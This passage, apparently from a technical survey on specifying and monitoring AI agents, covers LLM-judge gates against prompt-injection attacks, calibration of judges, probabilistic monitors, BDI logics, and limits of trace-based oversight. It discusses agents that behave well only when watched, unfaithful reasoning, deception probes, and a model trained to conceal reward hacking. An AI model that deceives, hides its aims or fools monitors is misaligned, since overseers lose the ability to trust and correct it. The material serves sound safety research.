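If something fools the judge, the rest of a Sapien policy still applies. In the summary example, the agent could still send only one email, and only to the person the user named. This protects R5 less, because without the judge the policy above would allow any message to any address. The shop could rely less on the judge by giving the agent fixed templates for most messages to couriers.

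Judges are also slow and sometimes too literal. In Sapien's tests, they added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task, while ordinary predicates took less than a millisecond per step. One judge rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the test environment stored it as a one-time payment. When Tiffany and colleagues cautiously assumed that an attacker could fool every judge, 82% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon were ones that only a judgement of meaning could have caught.

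### How errors spread through a formula

In temporal logic, R5 is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathit{send}(\mathit{to}, m) \wedge \neg\mathit{approved}(\mathit{to}) \rightarrow \neg\mathit{personal}(m)\bigr)$$

The gate lets a violation through if the judge misses personal data in the message *m*, and it blocks a harmless message if the judge flags personal data that isn't there. The address list limits both errors, because the judge's answer matters only for unapproved addresses.

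The effect of an error depends on the predicate's place in the formula. Under R5, a wrong "yes" from the judge blocks a harmless message. Under R2, which allows a refund only if the customer has confirmed, a wrong "yes" allows a refund without confirmation. The operator "once" makes this worse because a single false confirmation satisfies it for the rest of the run. If a judge mistakes 2% of ordinary messages for confirmations, the chance of at least one false confirmation in 20 such messages is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

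Misses accumulate in the same way. Let β be the chance that the judge misses a violation and *H* the number of steps. If every step is a violation and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - (1-\beta)^H$$

If a judge misses 5% of violations and all 20 steps are violations, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the steps are independent. If each step has only a one-in-ten chance of being a violation, the chance of a miss falls to about 9.5%. To keep that chance below 5% over 20 violating steps, the judge could miss only about one violation in 390.

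Errors often aren't independent. A judge that doesn't recognise a description of someone as personal data will probably miss it every time. In the extreme case, it catches all 20 violations or misses all 20. The chance of any leak is then only 5%, but if there is one, all 20 messages go out.

For the same reason, a second judge may add little, as with validators that miss the same errors. Two judges might each miss 5% of violations and wrongly block 10% of harmless messages. A gate that blocks when either one objects would then miss 0% to 5% of violations and wrongly block 10% to 20% of harmless messages, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap.

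### Misses and false blocks

Many judges return a score, and the gate blocks a message if the score reaches a threshold. Here are four messages to an unapproved address, with invented scores from 0 to 100:

| Message | Personal data? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Order 5160 is ready for collection." | No | 15 |
| "The lady with the guide dog on Mill Lane would like her parcel collected before noon." | Yes | 30 |
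| "Our returns desk is at 40 Dock Street." | No | 60 |
| "Please collect it from Ana Ruiz, 12 Mill Lane." | Yes | 85 |

With a threshold of 70, the gate blocks no harmless messages but misses the violation involving the lady with the guide dog. With a threshold of 30, it catches both violations but also blocks a harmless message giving the address of the returns desk. No threshold avoids both errors, because the returns desk message scores higher than the guide dog message.

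Ray applies a classical result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to this trade-off. For any given information and tolerated miss rate, there is a lowest rate of false blocks that any rule or combination of judges can achieve. The result covers single decisions, in which the gate's behaviour doesn't affect which messages the agent proposes.

More information can lower the limit, but only if the judge uses it. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and text that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case a higher score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108, and a model with half a billion parameters never distinguished the two cases.

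### Calibrating a threshold

Conformal calibration uses examples to set the threshold. The shop collects *n* messages that break R5, has the judge score them, and chooses the share δ of violations that it is willing to miss. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest of these scores, where

$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\delta \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. If *k* is 0, the gate blocks everything.

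Suppose a new violation resembles the old ones, so that its score is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. The gate misses it only if its score is among the lowest *k*, which has probability at most *k*/(*n* + 1), and this is at most δ. The bound holds even for a poor judge, but a poor judge will need such a low threshold that the gate blocks many harmless messages.

A 5% limit requires at least 19 examples, since *k* is 0 with fewer. Dividing the limit by 20 keeps the chance of any miss over 20 steps below 5%, but the resulting limit of 0.25% per step requires at least 399 examples. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this division, but the shop needs complete runs that resemble future ones.

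The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and future cases, so an unlucky set of examples can produce a threshold that misses more violations than the guaranteed average. Its main assumption is that future violations resemble the collected ones. If the shop starts selling hearing aids, an order may reveal a disability, and none of the old examples will look like that. Deliberate manipulation is a greater problem, because an attacker can try to make violations look unlike the examples, so a guarantee based on ordinary cases doesn't apply to manipulated input.

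Ray calibrated 23 judges on 132 items from AgentDojo: 97 ordinary user requests, which counted as compliant, and 35 attackers' goals, which counted as violations. Ray used half of the items to set each judge's threshold and the other half to test it. With a 5% limit on missed violations, every threshold blocked everything. This is weak evidence about the judges, because half of 35 violations is 17 or 18, and the method needs 19. With a 10% limit, Google's small open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of ordinary requests. With a 20% limit, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper bound on that estimate was 26.4%, so the true rate could be above the limit.

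This benchmark is narrow and may well underestimate how judges would do on R5. The judges saw each instruction without the surrounding conversation. The labels depended on whether the instruction came from a user or an attacker, which the judges couldn't see, and some attackers' goals look like ordinary requests. On Ray's 60 labelled tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter model with a 10% limit missed 6.4% of violations and wrongly blocked only 3% of permitted calls. A shop would have to calibrate on its own messages to know which result is closer to its case.

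VEPA controls errors rule by rule instead. A language model proposes rules from feedback on earlier decisions, and a rule takes effect only after enough feedback has agreed with it. If *s* cases agree with the rule and *c* contradict it, the estimate of its error rate *q* is the distribution

$$q \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_0 + c,\; \beta_0 + s)$$

where α₀ and β₀ represent the starting assumption. The rule becomes active when a high quantile of this distribution falls below a set limit. For example, if all error rates are equally likely at the start and the 95% quantile has to be below 5%, a rule needs 58 correct decisions without a mistake.

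For a rule that refuses messages, this limits false blocks but not misses. If the model that fills in the record marks the message about the guide dog as public, the rule doesn't apply, so the leak doesn't count against that rule. It would count only against a rule that explicitly allows public messages, if the policy has one.

On three test sets, VEPA's active rules eventually covered about 80% to 89% of actions, and they made better decisions on those actions than the competing gates. But on two of the sets, the final F1 scores were 0.81 and 0.76, where 1 means no errors. The rules give the same decision every time, but a considerable share of those decisions are wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the evidence requirement, the score on a mixed set fell by only 0.03, but it fell by 0.13 when they removed the verifier.

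### What the agent does after a block

A judge's scores on a fixed set of items aren't enough to predict how well a gate will work, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Suppose two agents behave identically without a gate, but when a gate blocks an email, the first passes the case to a manager and the second rewords the email and tries again. Records of ungated runs can't distinguish these agents, but the second needs a gate that can also catch the reworded email. Ray uses this example to prove that no analysis of judges' scores and ungated runs can always predict how well a gate will perform.

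A gate can do better if it remembers what it has blocked. Ray worked through a small model in which a blocked agent makes one more proposal. The new proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked one had a high score and 2% of the time if it had a low score, but the judge gives it the same score in both cases. With unsafe runs limited to 5%, the best gate that remembers the earlier score wrongly blocks an average of 0.55 proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and step, and 1.14 for the best fixed threshold.

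Ray also ran an agent under attack with and without a gate, using small Qwen models for both the agent and the judges:

| Gate | Share of calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The strictest gate stopped most attacks by blocking most of the agent's calls. In the 560 runs on office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strictest gate blocked 85% of calls and lowered completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. The ungated agent completed only a quarter of its tasks, far fewer than current models would, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how much a gate would hinder an agent today.

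In a separate comparison of 389 matched cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray treats those five as proof that blocking can lead an agent into new violations. This is plausible, but the five cases don't prove it. Some may be due to chance, since the same 389 cases without a gate produced 45 successful attacks in one round and 38 in another.

How an agent responds to a block also depends on whether the task can be done another way. On Toolathlon, Sapien's agents recovered from 84% of blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 31% of blocked calls led to a permitted one, mostly because the blocked call was the change the user had asked for.

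### Probability inside the specification

Since agents and judges both make mistakes, an author may prefer to state an acceptable probability of failure in the rule itself. Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, makes this possible. It considers all the ways in which a run could continue from a given state, together with their probabilities. "The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%" is

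$$\mathcal{P}_{\le 0.01}\,[\,\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{unsafe}\,]$$

The author still has to decide whether 1% is acceptable. If the shop applies this rule to each of its 10,000 monthly conversations, it accepts an average of up to 100 a month with a leak.

To evaluate such a formula, a program needs a model of the agent's behaviour. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. In the paper's main example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard estimates the probabilities by counting moves in the recorded runs. For instance, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the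 stove being on, so that move has a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard can also add one to the count of every possible move, so that a move missing from the runs doesn't get a probability of zero.

A smaller version with invented numbers shows the calculation. With the stove on and the agent in the kitchen, it turns the stove off and finishes 80% of the time and walks out 20% of the time. Once outside, it returns in time 70% of the time and stays away too long 30% of the time. Let *x* be the chance of eventually breaking the rule from inside the kitchen and *y* the chance from outside. Then

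$$x = 0.2\,y, \qquad y = 0.7\,x + 0.3$$

so *x* is about 7% and *y* about 35%. When the agent walks out, its chance of staying safe falls from 93% to 65%, although it hasn't broken any rule yet. A monitor that requires at least 90% would intervene at that point.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the model's prompt:

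| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness, but its rate of unsafe behaviour was still high, at 14.1%. Stopping the run was safer, but the agent completed only about one task in ten.

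ProbGuard was also tested on a driving simulator, whose software doesn't use a language model. When the monitor required a 30% chance of staying safe, it warned up to 15.8 seconds before a violation and raised no false alarms. At 50%, the false alarm rate was 75%. At 70%, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the longer warnings mean little.

The learned probabilities are rough, because each chain came from only 30 recorded runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 185 runs in the driving domain and 530 in the household one, and sometimes far more, to estimate the chance of staying safe to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Even that precision is much too low to support a claim of "at most 1%". Without a Markov chain, supporting such a claim with 95% confidence would take 299 independent runs with no unsafe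 state.

A Markov chain assumes that the future depends only on the current state. If an agent behaves differently after a warning and the state doesn't record that warning, the predicted probabilities will be wrong, and collecting more runs won't correct them. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantees don't cover such omissions.

For R5, a judge would also have to decide which states are unsafe. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a leak, and the judge misses 5% of leaks and raises a false alarm in 2% of harmless conversations. It will report leaks in about 2.9% of conversations, so an agent that meets the 1% limit would appear to break it. Roughly two-thirds of these reports will be false.

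### Theories of natural-language predicates

A judge normally answers each question separately, although the answers should be consistent with each other. Barke and Murali propose "natural-language theories", collections of predicates that learned models evaluate, with explicit relations between the predicates.

A theory has to represent context. What counts as a "busy intersection" depends on the time of day and the size of the town. Whether something is "personal data" depends partly on who receives it. An order number identifies a customer to a courier who can search the shop's database, but to almost nobody else. The predicate in R5 should therefore be *personal*(*m*, *to*), with the recipient as an argument. Barke and Murali suggest several ways to represent such meanings, including probabilities, degrees of confidence, and defeasible rules that new evidence can revise.

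A theory would also record which predicates entail or exclude others. In Barke and Murali's examples, a busy intersection entails yielding before a turn, and "rotten food" is incompatible with "safe to eat". For R5, "contains a customer's home address" could entail "contains personal data", and "contains only anonymous statistics" could exclude it. These relations can expose a judge's mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. If a judge gives a 70% probability that a message contains a customer's home address but only a 40% probability that it contains personal data, at least one figure must be wrong. The gate could then hold the message for a person to read.

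Some of these relations have exceptions. For example, a customer who trades from home may have published the address as a business address. Barke and Murali therefore allow soft entailments as well as hard ones, but they know of no well-developed formal way to record either kind, and they call solvers for such theories completely unexplored. They recommend building on Wikidata and older projects such as Cyc, which encoded common sense as axioms. Another difficulty is that people can express one concept in many ways, so a relation written for "home address" should also apply to "the place where she lives". Even a complete theory would catch only inconsistent answers. If a judge finds neither an address nor personal data in the message about the guide dog, its answers are consistent and the courier still receives the message.

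## Beliefs, goals and intentions

Whether an agent follows R5 depends on what its message contains. R6 forbids the agent to assert an order status it has not checked, so compliance also depends on what the agent knew when it wrote the message. An agent that tells a customer "Your order has shipped" follows R6 if it has read the order record and breaks it if it is guessing. Long before language models, researchers developed logics and programming languages for rules about what an agent believes, wants and intends. They designed these for agents that stored beliefs and plans as ordinary data, and much of what people could verify about the agents depended on that.

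### What it means to know something

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, defines knowledge by what an agent can't tell apart. Write *s* ~ *t* if the agent has the same information in situations *s* and *t*. The agent knows *p* in *s*, written *Kp*, under this condition:

$$s \models Kp \quad\text{iff}\quad \forall t:\; s \sim t \Rightarrow t \models p$$

In words, *p* holds in every situation that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. Suppose the recorded status of order 5417 is "packed". The parcel may still be in the warehouse, or the courier may have collected it a minute ago. The agent can't tell which, so it doesn't know that the order has shipped, even if it has. Now suppose the recorded status is "shipped", which the shop enters only after the courier has scanned the parcel. The order has then shipped in every situation that fits the record, so the agent knows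 that it has shipped.

For knowledge, the actual situation is always among those the agent can't rule out, so whatever the agent knows is true. Belief is defined the same way, except that the agent may have wrongly ruled out the actual situation.

Both definitions treat the agent as a perfect reasoner. An agent that has the shop's policy and the order record "knows" whether a refund is due, even if it never works this out. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. The definitions describe what information an agent has better than they describe what it will conclude from that information.

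### Intention as commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined intention in terms of goals and beliefs. They wanted principles that could serve as specifications for artificial agents and also approximate a theory of human action. The page *Cohen and Levesque*, from an online survey of agent research written in 1994, gives the definition in two steps:

- An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it wants *p* to become true, believes that *p* is not true yet, and keeps the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.
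- An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of reaching a state in which it believes it is about to do the action, and then doing it.

Requiring the belief in the second step excludes accidents. An agent that meant to refund order 4812 but typed 4821 has refunded order 4821 without intending to.

A persistent goal of settling a claim resembles R7 but is weaker, because the agent may drop the goal if it wrongly concludes that the parcel is lost and the claim can never be settled. The agent would still meet the definition of having a persistent goal, even though the customer has not been paid.

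Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intention equal status with belief and desire, which is what "BDI" stands for. Their possible worlds are trees, whose branches represent the choices open to the agent. An agent intends whatever is true in all the worlds that it has committed itself to trying to bring about. One of their axioms links intention to belief:

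$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi) \rightarrow \mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi))$$

Under one axiom, if an agent intends something, it believes that it intends it. Two other axioms together imply that if an agent intends to keep open a way of settling a claim, it also believes that such a way exists.

An agent in this logic need not intend everything it foresees. Rao and Georgeff use the example of someone who intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt, but doesn't intend the pain. They say Cohen and Levesque's logic forces an agent to adopt as goals whatever it believes is inevitable. The distinction between intending and foreseeing would matter to a shop with the rule "the agent may not aim to discourage claims". An agent that correctly rejects invalid claims will foresee that some customers give up, and this should not count as breaking the rule.

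The logic can also describe how stubborn an agent is. The table applies three kinds of commitment to an agent that intends to get the return for order 4821:

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Effect on order 4821 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | It keeps asking for a parcel that the courier has lost |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | It stops when the courier confirms the loss |
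| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | It also stops if the customer withdraws the claim |

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. By definition, such an agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, and another axiom says that no intention lasts forever. They note that the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intention. Proving that the agent actually succeeds takes a further axiom, that its beliefs are true. The axioms describe an ideal agent, and someone still has to show that a given program satisfies them.

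### Programs that store beliefs and plans

*Formal Methods and Agent-Based Systems* (Luck and d'Inverno) describes a field divided between practical applications and sophisticated logics, with little work connecting the two. One way to connect them is to describe exactly a system already in use. *A Formal Specification of dMARS* (d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues, 1998) does this for dMARS, the successor to the Procedural Reasoning System, an agent architecture with applications from fault diagnosis on the space shuttle to air traffic management. The specification is written in Z, a language based on set theory for describing a system's states and the operations that change them.

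A belief in dMARS is a plain fact such as `received(4821)`, or the negation of one. A plan has six parts, and a single plan could include most of R2:

| Part of the plan | Refund plan for order 4821 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent gets the goal of making `settled(4821)` true |
| Beliefs needed to start | `received(4821)` and `confirmed(4821)` |
| Body | `issue_refund(4821, 127)` |
| Condition that must stay true | `not reopened(4821)` |
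| On success | Add the belief `settled(4821)` |
| On failure | Add the belief `needs_manager(4821)` |

When an event arrives, the agent looks for plans whose trigger matches the event and whose starting conditions follow from its beliefs. It picks one and puts it on a stack of plans in progress. In dMARS, such a stack is called an intention. Programmers write all the plans in advance, so the agent never invents one.

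3APL, another agent language, adds rules that revise plans. Programmers write these rules in advance too. *A Formal Architecture for the 3APL Agent Programming Language*, by d'Inverno, Hindriks and Luck, gives the example of an assistant that schedules meetings. If the assistant is about to book a slot that is no longer free, a rule replaces that step with the goal of finding another time.

Concurrent MetateM runs the specification itself as the program. *Fisher* (1994), a page in the same survey, explains that each agent receives a temporal logic formula and runs by building, step by step, a sequence of states that makes the formula true. The agent provably satisfies its specification if that is possible at all. For R7, the agent would carry each open claim forward as a commitment until it settled or escalated the claim. The condition matters because an agent can choose to escalate a claim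 but can't make a customer post a parcel. Only prototypes existed in 1994.

### What could be verified, and why

Because these agents store their beliefs, a program can look them up. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) presents AJPF, which extends a tool that explores every possible execution of a Java program. To evaluate "the agent believes *p*" at some point in a run, AJPF checks whether *p* follows from the agent's stored facts, using the procedure the agent uses to choose its plans. *Automated verification of multi-agent programs* (Muller, Fisher and colleagues) calls such operators "shallow", which seems apt because evaluating them doesn't require surveying possible worlds. The agent believes only what it has stored or can derive with its own rules, so logical omniscience is not a problem. The agent can also distinguish between not believing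 that a parcel has arrived and believing that it hasn't.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, used this to replace a hard question with an easier one. To prove that nothing bad ever happens, a verifier needs a model of the physical world. They instead checked that the agent never believes that something bad happens:

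$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{bad} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \mathbf{G}\,\mathrm{B}\,\neg\mathit{bad}$$

where B means "the agent believes". The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. The checker makes no assumptions about the world and tries every combination of information that the agent could receive.

Suppose the agent in the refund plan learns whether the return has arrived, whether the customer has confirmed, and whether the warehouse has reopened the return. There are eight combinations of answers, and the plan should pay in only one. The checker can go through all eight, including cases where an answer changes while the plan is running.

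The result covers the agent's decisions, not their effects. If the warehouse scans the wrong parcel, the agent will believe the return has arrived and will pay, and the verified property will still be true. Dennis and colleagues state this limit and consider the method most useful for asking whether an agent would decide as a human operator would with the same information. They applied it to search and rescue, satellites and cruise control.

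The approach is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a BDI agent for a system's high-level decisions for this reason. AJPF checks the same code that will later run, and because it does so beforehand, it doesn't slow the agent down.

### Agents without a list of beliefs

An agent built on a language model has no equivalent of the belief base in dMARS. Some of its information is text in the model's input, and some is spread over billions of numerical weights. It may write down a plan, but its later steps need not follow it. AJPF would therefore have no beliefs to look up and no fixed set of plans to explore.

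A developer can restore part of the old structure by having a small BDI program make the payment decisions, while the language model turns customers' messages into beliefs and writes the replies. The payment decisions could then be verified in the old way. If the model misread a message, however, the program would receive a false belief, as with the scan of the wrong parcel, and the proof would not cover that error.

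The list of beliefs can instead be kept outside the agent. Barke and Murali describe a monitor that records which facts the trace has established, where each fact came from and which duties are still outstanding. This record resembles the belief base that a dMARS agent stores and acts on, but it lists what the agent would be justified in believing, and the model may be acting on something else.

Barke and Murali propose two rules for individual agents. The grounded-belief rule requires an agent to act only on beliefs it can derive from what it has observed. The revision-consistent rule forbids it to act on a belief that later evidence has contradicted. They class the second rule as speculation because they did not find it in existing work on agents.

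### Two versions of R6

With a belief operator, R6 could say that the agent asserts a status only if it believes it:

$$\forall o,s:\;\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathit{say}(o,s) \rightarrow \mathrm{B}\,\mathit{status}(o,s)\bigr)$$

Checking this formula requires access to the model's internals. The other version requires evidence, in the form of a recent lookup that nothing has contradicted:

$$\forall o,s:\;\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathit{say}(o,s) \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{contradicted}(o,s)\ \mathbf{S}_{\le 10\,\mathrm{min}}\ \mathit{lookup}(o,s))\bigr)$$

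The time limit on "since" means that the lookup must have happened in the last ten minutes. Barke and Murali justify such limits with the example of a calendar agent, which should check someone's availability again if it first checked early in a conversation and creates the meeting much later. Ten minutes is arbitrary, and the shop might allow an hour for a status that changes once a day.

Here is a trace for order 5417 in which the agent makes the same statement four times:

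| Time | Event | Evidence version of R6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A lookup returns "packed" | |
| 10:01 | The agent writes "Your order has shipped" | Broken, because no lookup supports it |
| 10:05 | A lookup returns "shipped" | |
| 10:06 | The agent writes it again | Satisfied |
| 10:08 | The courier reports that it never received the parcel | |
| 10:09 | The agent writes it again | Broken, because the courier's report contradicts it |
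| 10:12 | The courier finds the parcel, and a lookup returns "shipped" | |
| 10:30 | The agent writes it again | Broken, because the lookup is 18 minutes old |

A monitor can fill in the last column from the trace, but it needs a judge to recognise what a message asserts unless the agent states order statuses only through a template. Nobody could fill it in for the belief version. If the model was confident at 10:01 that packed orders have shipped, it complied with the belief version even though it had no good evidence. For a shop that cares about accurate messages, the evidence version is a better rule and is easier to check.

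The author also has to specify which inferences the monitor may draw. A lookup that returns "delivered" supports the statement "Your order has shipped", but the monitor needs a rule to make that inference. Without such a rule, it will reject some true and well-founded statements.

### Honesty and hidden aims

The evidence version can't express honesty. Suppose an order is recorded as "shipped", but the customer sends a photo of the parcel still on the shop's counter. The monitor has no event for what a photo shows, so it accepts "Your order has shipped". The model may have failed to recognise the parcel, which would be a mistake, or recognised it and written the sentence anyway, which would be a lie. The trace is the same in both cases, though the shop would want to respond very differently. The same difficulty arises when a standard defines messages by what the sender believes, as FIPA's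 agent communication language did.

An agent can also mislead when every statement it makes is supported. It could report the status of every order correctly and never mention that the customer is owed a refund. A rule can require it to mention refunds, but the shop has to think of each omission in advance.

Hidden aims are harder still to detect from traces. An agent might follow every rule only because it expects someone to read its traces. As long as it behaves well, its traces are identical to those of a trustworthy agent, so a monitor that reads only traces must give both the same verdict. A gate will still stop the agent if it later attempts a forbidden refund, whatever its aims. Being unable to tell the two agents apart therefore matters most for actions that no rule covers.

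A language model cannot be relied on to report its own intentions accurately. In the logic of Rao and Georgeff, an agent believes that it has the intentions it has, so an honest agent could report them, but nothing guarantees that a language model has such beliefs. Its written reasoning is useful evidence but an incomplete record. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models hints that changed their answers, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time.

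### Reading beliefs from inside the model

Some researchers hope that interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, will supply the missing predicate. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate, for example, whether the model is being deceptive.

Probes for deception have given encouraging results, but they fall well short of a belief operator. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B in situations such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, only about one alarm in eleven will be correct.

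It is also unclear what a probe detects. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that earlier probes, which were supposed to show whether a model took a sentence to be true, failed on simple variations such as negated sentences. A probe may detect something that merely correlates with truth in its training examples. There is no belief base to check the probe's results against, so researchers have to infer the model's beliefs from its behaviour, which the probe was meant to make unnecessary.

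The best-known evidence on hidden aims is an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Access to the model's internals probably helped, but so did the training data. An investigation by a team of experts is also very different from a predicate that a gate can evaluate before each message.

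These experiments used models that are now old, and a probe must be retrained for each new model. For now, a specification language could reasonably treat *believes*(*p*) as a fallible predicate with a stated error rate, like a judge's answer. A shop could use it to select conversations for human review, and use the evidence version of R6 to block messages.

### Goals as rewards and as formulas

A developer can also specify a goal in training. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, developers usually state the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent is trained to maximise the expected total of these numbers. The reward function is Markov if the number depends only on the current state and action.

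David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some simple goals have no Markov reward function. R4 can serve as an example. Suppose each conversation starts with a file that either does or doesn't include a health note, and the agent then offers a voucher of $20 or $50. R4 accepts an agent that offers everyone $20 and one that offers everyone $50, and rejects any agent whose offer depends on the note. Let *x*₂₀ and *x*₅₀ be the contributions to the expected reward from each offer to customers with a note, and *y*₂₀ and *y*₅₀ the contributions from customers without one. Both acceptable agents must score higher than both unacceptable ones, which requires in particular

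$$x_{20} + y_{20} > x_{20} + y_{50} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{50} + y_{50} > x_{50} + y_{20}$$

The first inequality implies *y*₂₀ > *y*₅₀ and the second implies *y*₅₀ > *y*₂₀, so no reward function satisfies both. The shop could reward $50 for everyone, but that rule is stricter than R4.

Many other cases can be handled by including more of the past in the state, much as history variables turn rules about order into invariants. A language model's input often contains the whole conversation, so a reward can depend on whether the agent followed R2. This doesn't help with R4, because the two customers appear in different conversations. For small environments described in full, Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward function or determines that none exists.

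R7 shows a different mismatch. Training usually discounts later rewards so that the total stays finite. Suppose settling a claim earns 1 point and each day of delay reduces this by 1%. A hasty method that settles 90% of claims at once and loses the rest earns 0.90 points per claim. A careful method that settles every claim after 30 days earns 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The hasty method scores higher, although only the careful one satisfies R7. A smaller discount would fix this example, but a long enough delay would bring the problem back. Temporal logic has the opposite weakness, because a settlement after two years satisfies R7 just as fully as one after two days.

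In 2024, Rohan Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for stating objectives. They treated an objective as a ranking of policies, where a policy is a complete way of behaving, and called one formalism at least as expressive as another if it can state every ranking that the other can. Some formalisms can't be ordered this way. Temporal logic, rewards averaged over an unlimited run, and reward machines, which add a finite memory to the reward function, can each express a task that the other two can't. The researchers found no formalism that was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. A specification language for agents will therefore probably need both formulas to define acceptable behaviour and numbers to rank the alternatives.

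Neither notation describes what a trained model is trying to do. A reward function specifies what training reinforced, and a model can score well on it for reasons its developers did not intend.

### What groups of agents know and can do

When several agents work together, a rule may concern what they know about each other. Barke and Murali suggest that two agents should not commit to a joint plan unless each knows the plan and each knows that the other knows it. The rule is meant to keep one agent from carrying out something other than what another planned.

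Suppose a planning agent sends a refund plan to a payment agent. When the message arrives, the payment agent knows the plan and knows that the planner, which wrote it, knows it too. The planner doesn't know that the message arrived until it receives an acknowledgement. At that point, each agent knows that the other knows the plan. The payment agent can't be sure of this, since the acknowledgement might have been lost, but a monitor that reads both agents' logs can check it.

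A stronger rule could require common knowledge, in which everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in the 1980s that agents can't reach this by exchanging messages that might get lost, however many they send, so under such a rule the two agents could never start. The rule from Barke and Murali requires only a level of shared knowledge that agents can reach. With language models, however, a log shows only that a message became part of an agent's input, and the message may not affect what the model does.

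Other rules concern what a group is able to bring about. Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, has an operator for this. The formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩**F** *p* means that the agents in group *A* have a strategy that eventually makes *p* true, whatever everyone else does. For example:

$$\langle\langle \mathit{agent}, \mathit{manager} \rangle\rangle\,\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{settled} \qquad\qquad \neg\langle\langle \mathit{agent}, \mathit{customer} \rangle\rangle\,\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{unapproved}$$

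The formula on the left means that the agent and the manager can settle the claim without anyone else's cooperation. It is false if settlement requires the return and the customer never posts it, which is why R7 needs the option to escalate. The formula on the right means that the agent and a dishonest customer can't obtain an unapproved refund above $200 even if they work together. The tests of Sapien checked much the same property for an agent under an attacker's control.

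These formulas depend on each party's tools and permissions, so a developer can check them before choosing a model. The agent may not find the strategy even if the formula on the left is true, but a true formula on the right holds for any model, provided the tools are described correctly.

ATL becomes much harder to use when agents can't see everything. In its basic form, a strategy may depend on facts the agent can't observe, such as which tablet is inside an unopened parcel. Checking a formula in this form takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. If strategies may use only what each agent has seen, and agents can remember the whole past, no general method can decide whether a formula is true. For the formula on the right, the basic form errs on the safe side, because it gives the agent and the customer more information than they have.

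## Writing a specification and checking that it says what was meant

Every formula so far depends on its author having translated the rule correctly. Translation errors are easy to make and can go unnoticed for a long time, because a wrong formula still produces verdicts.

### From an intention to a formula

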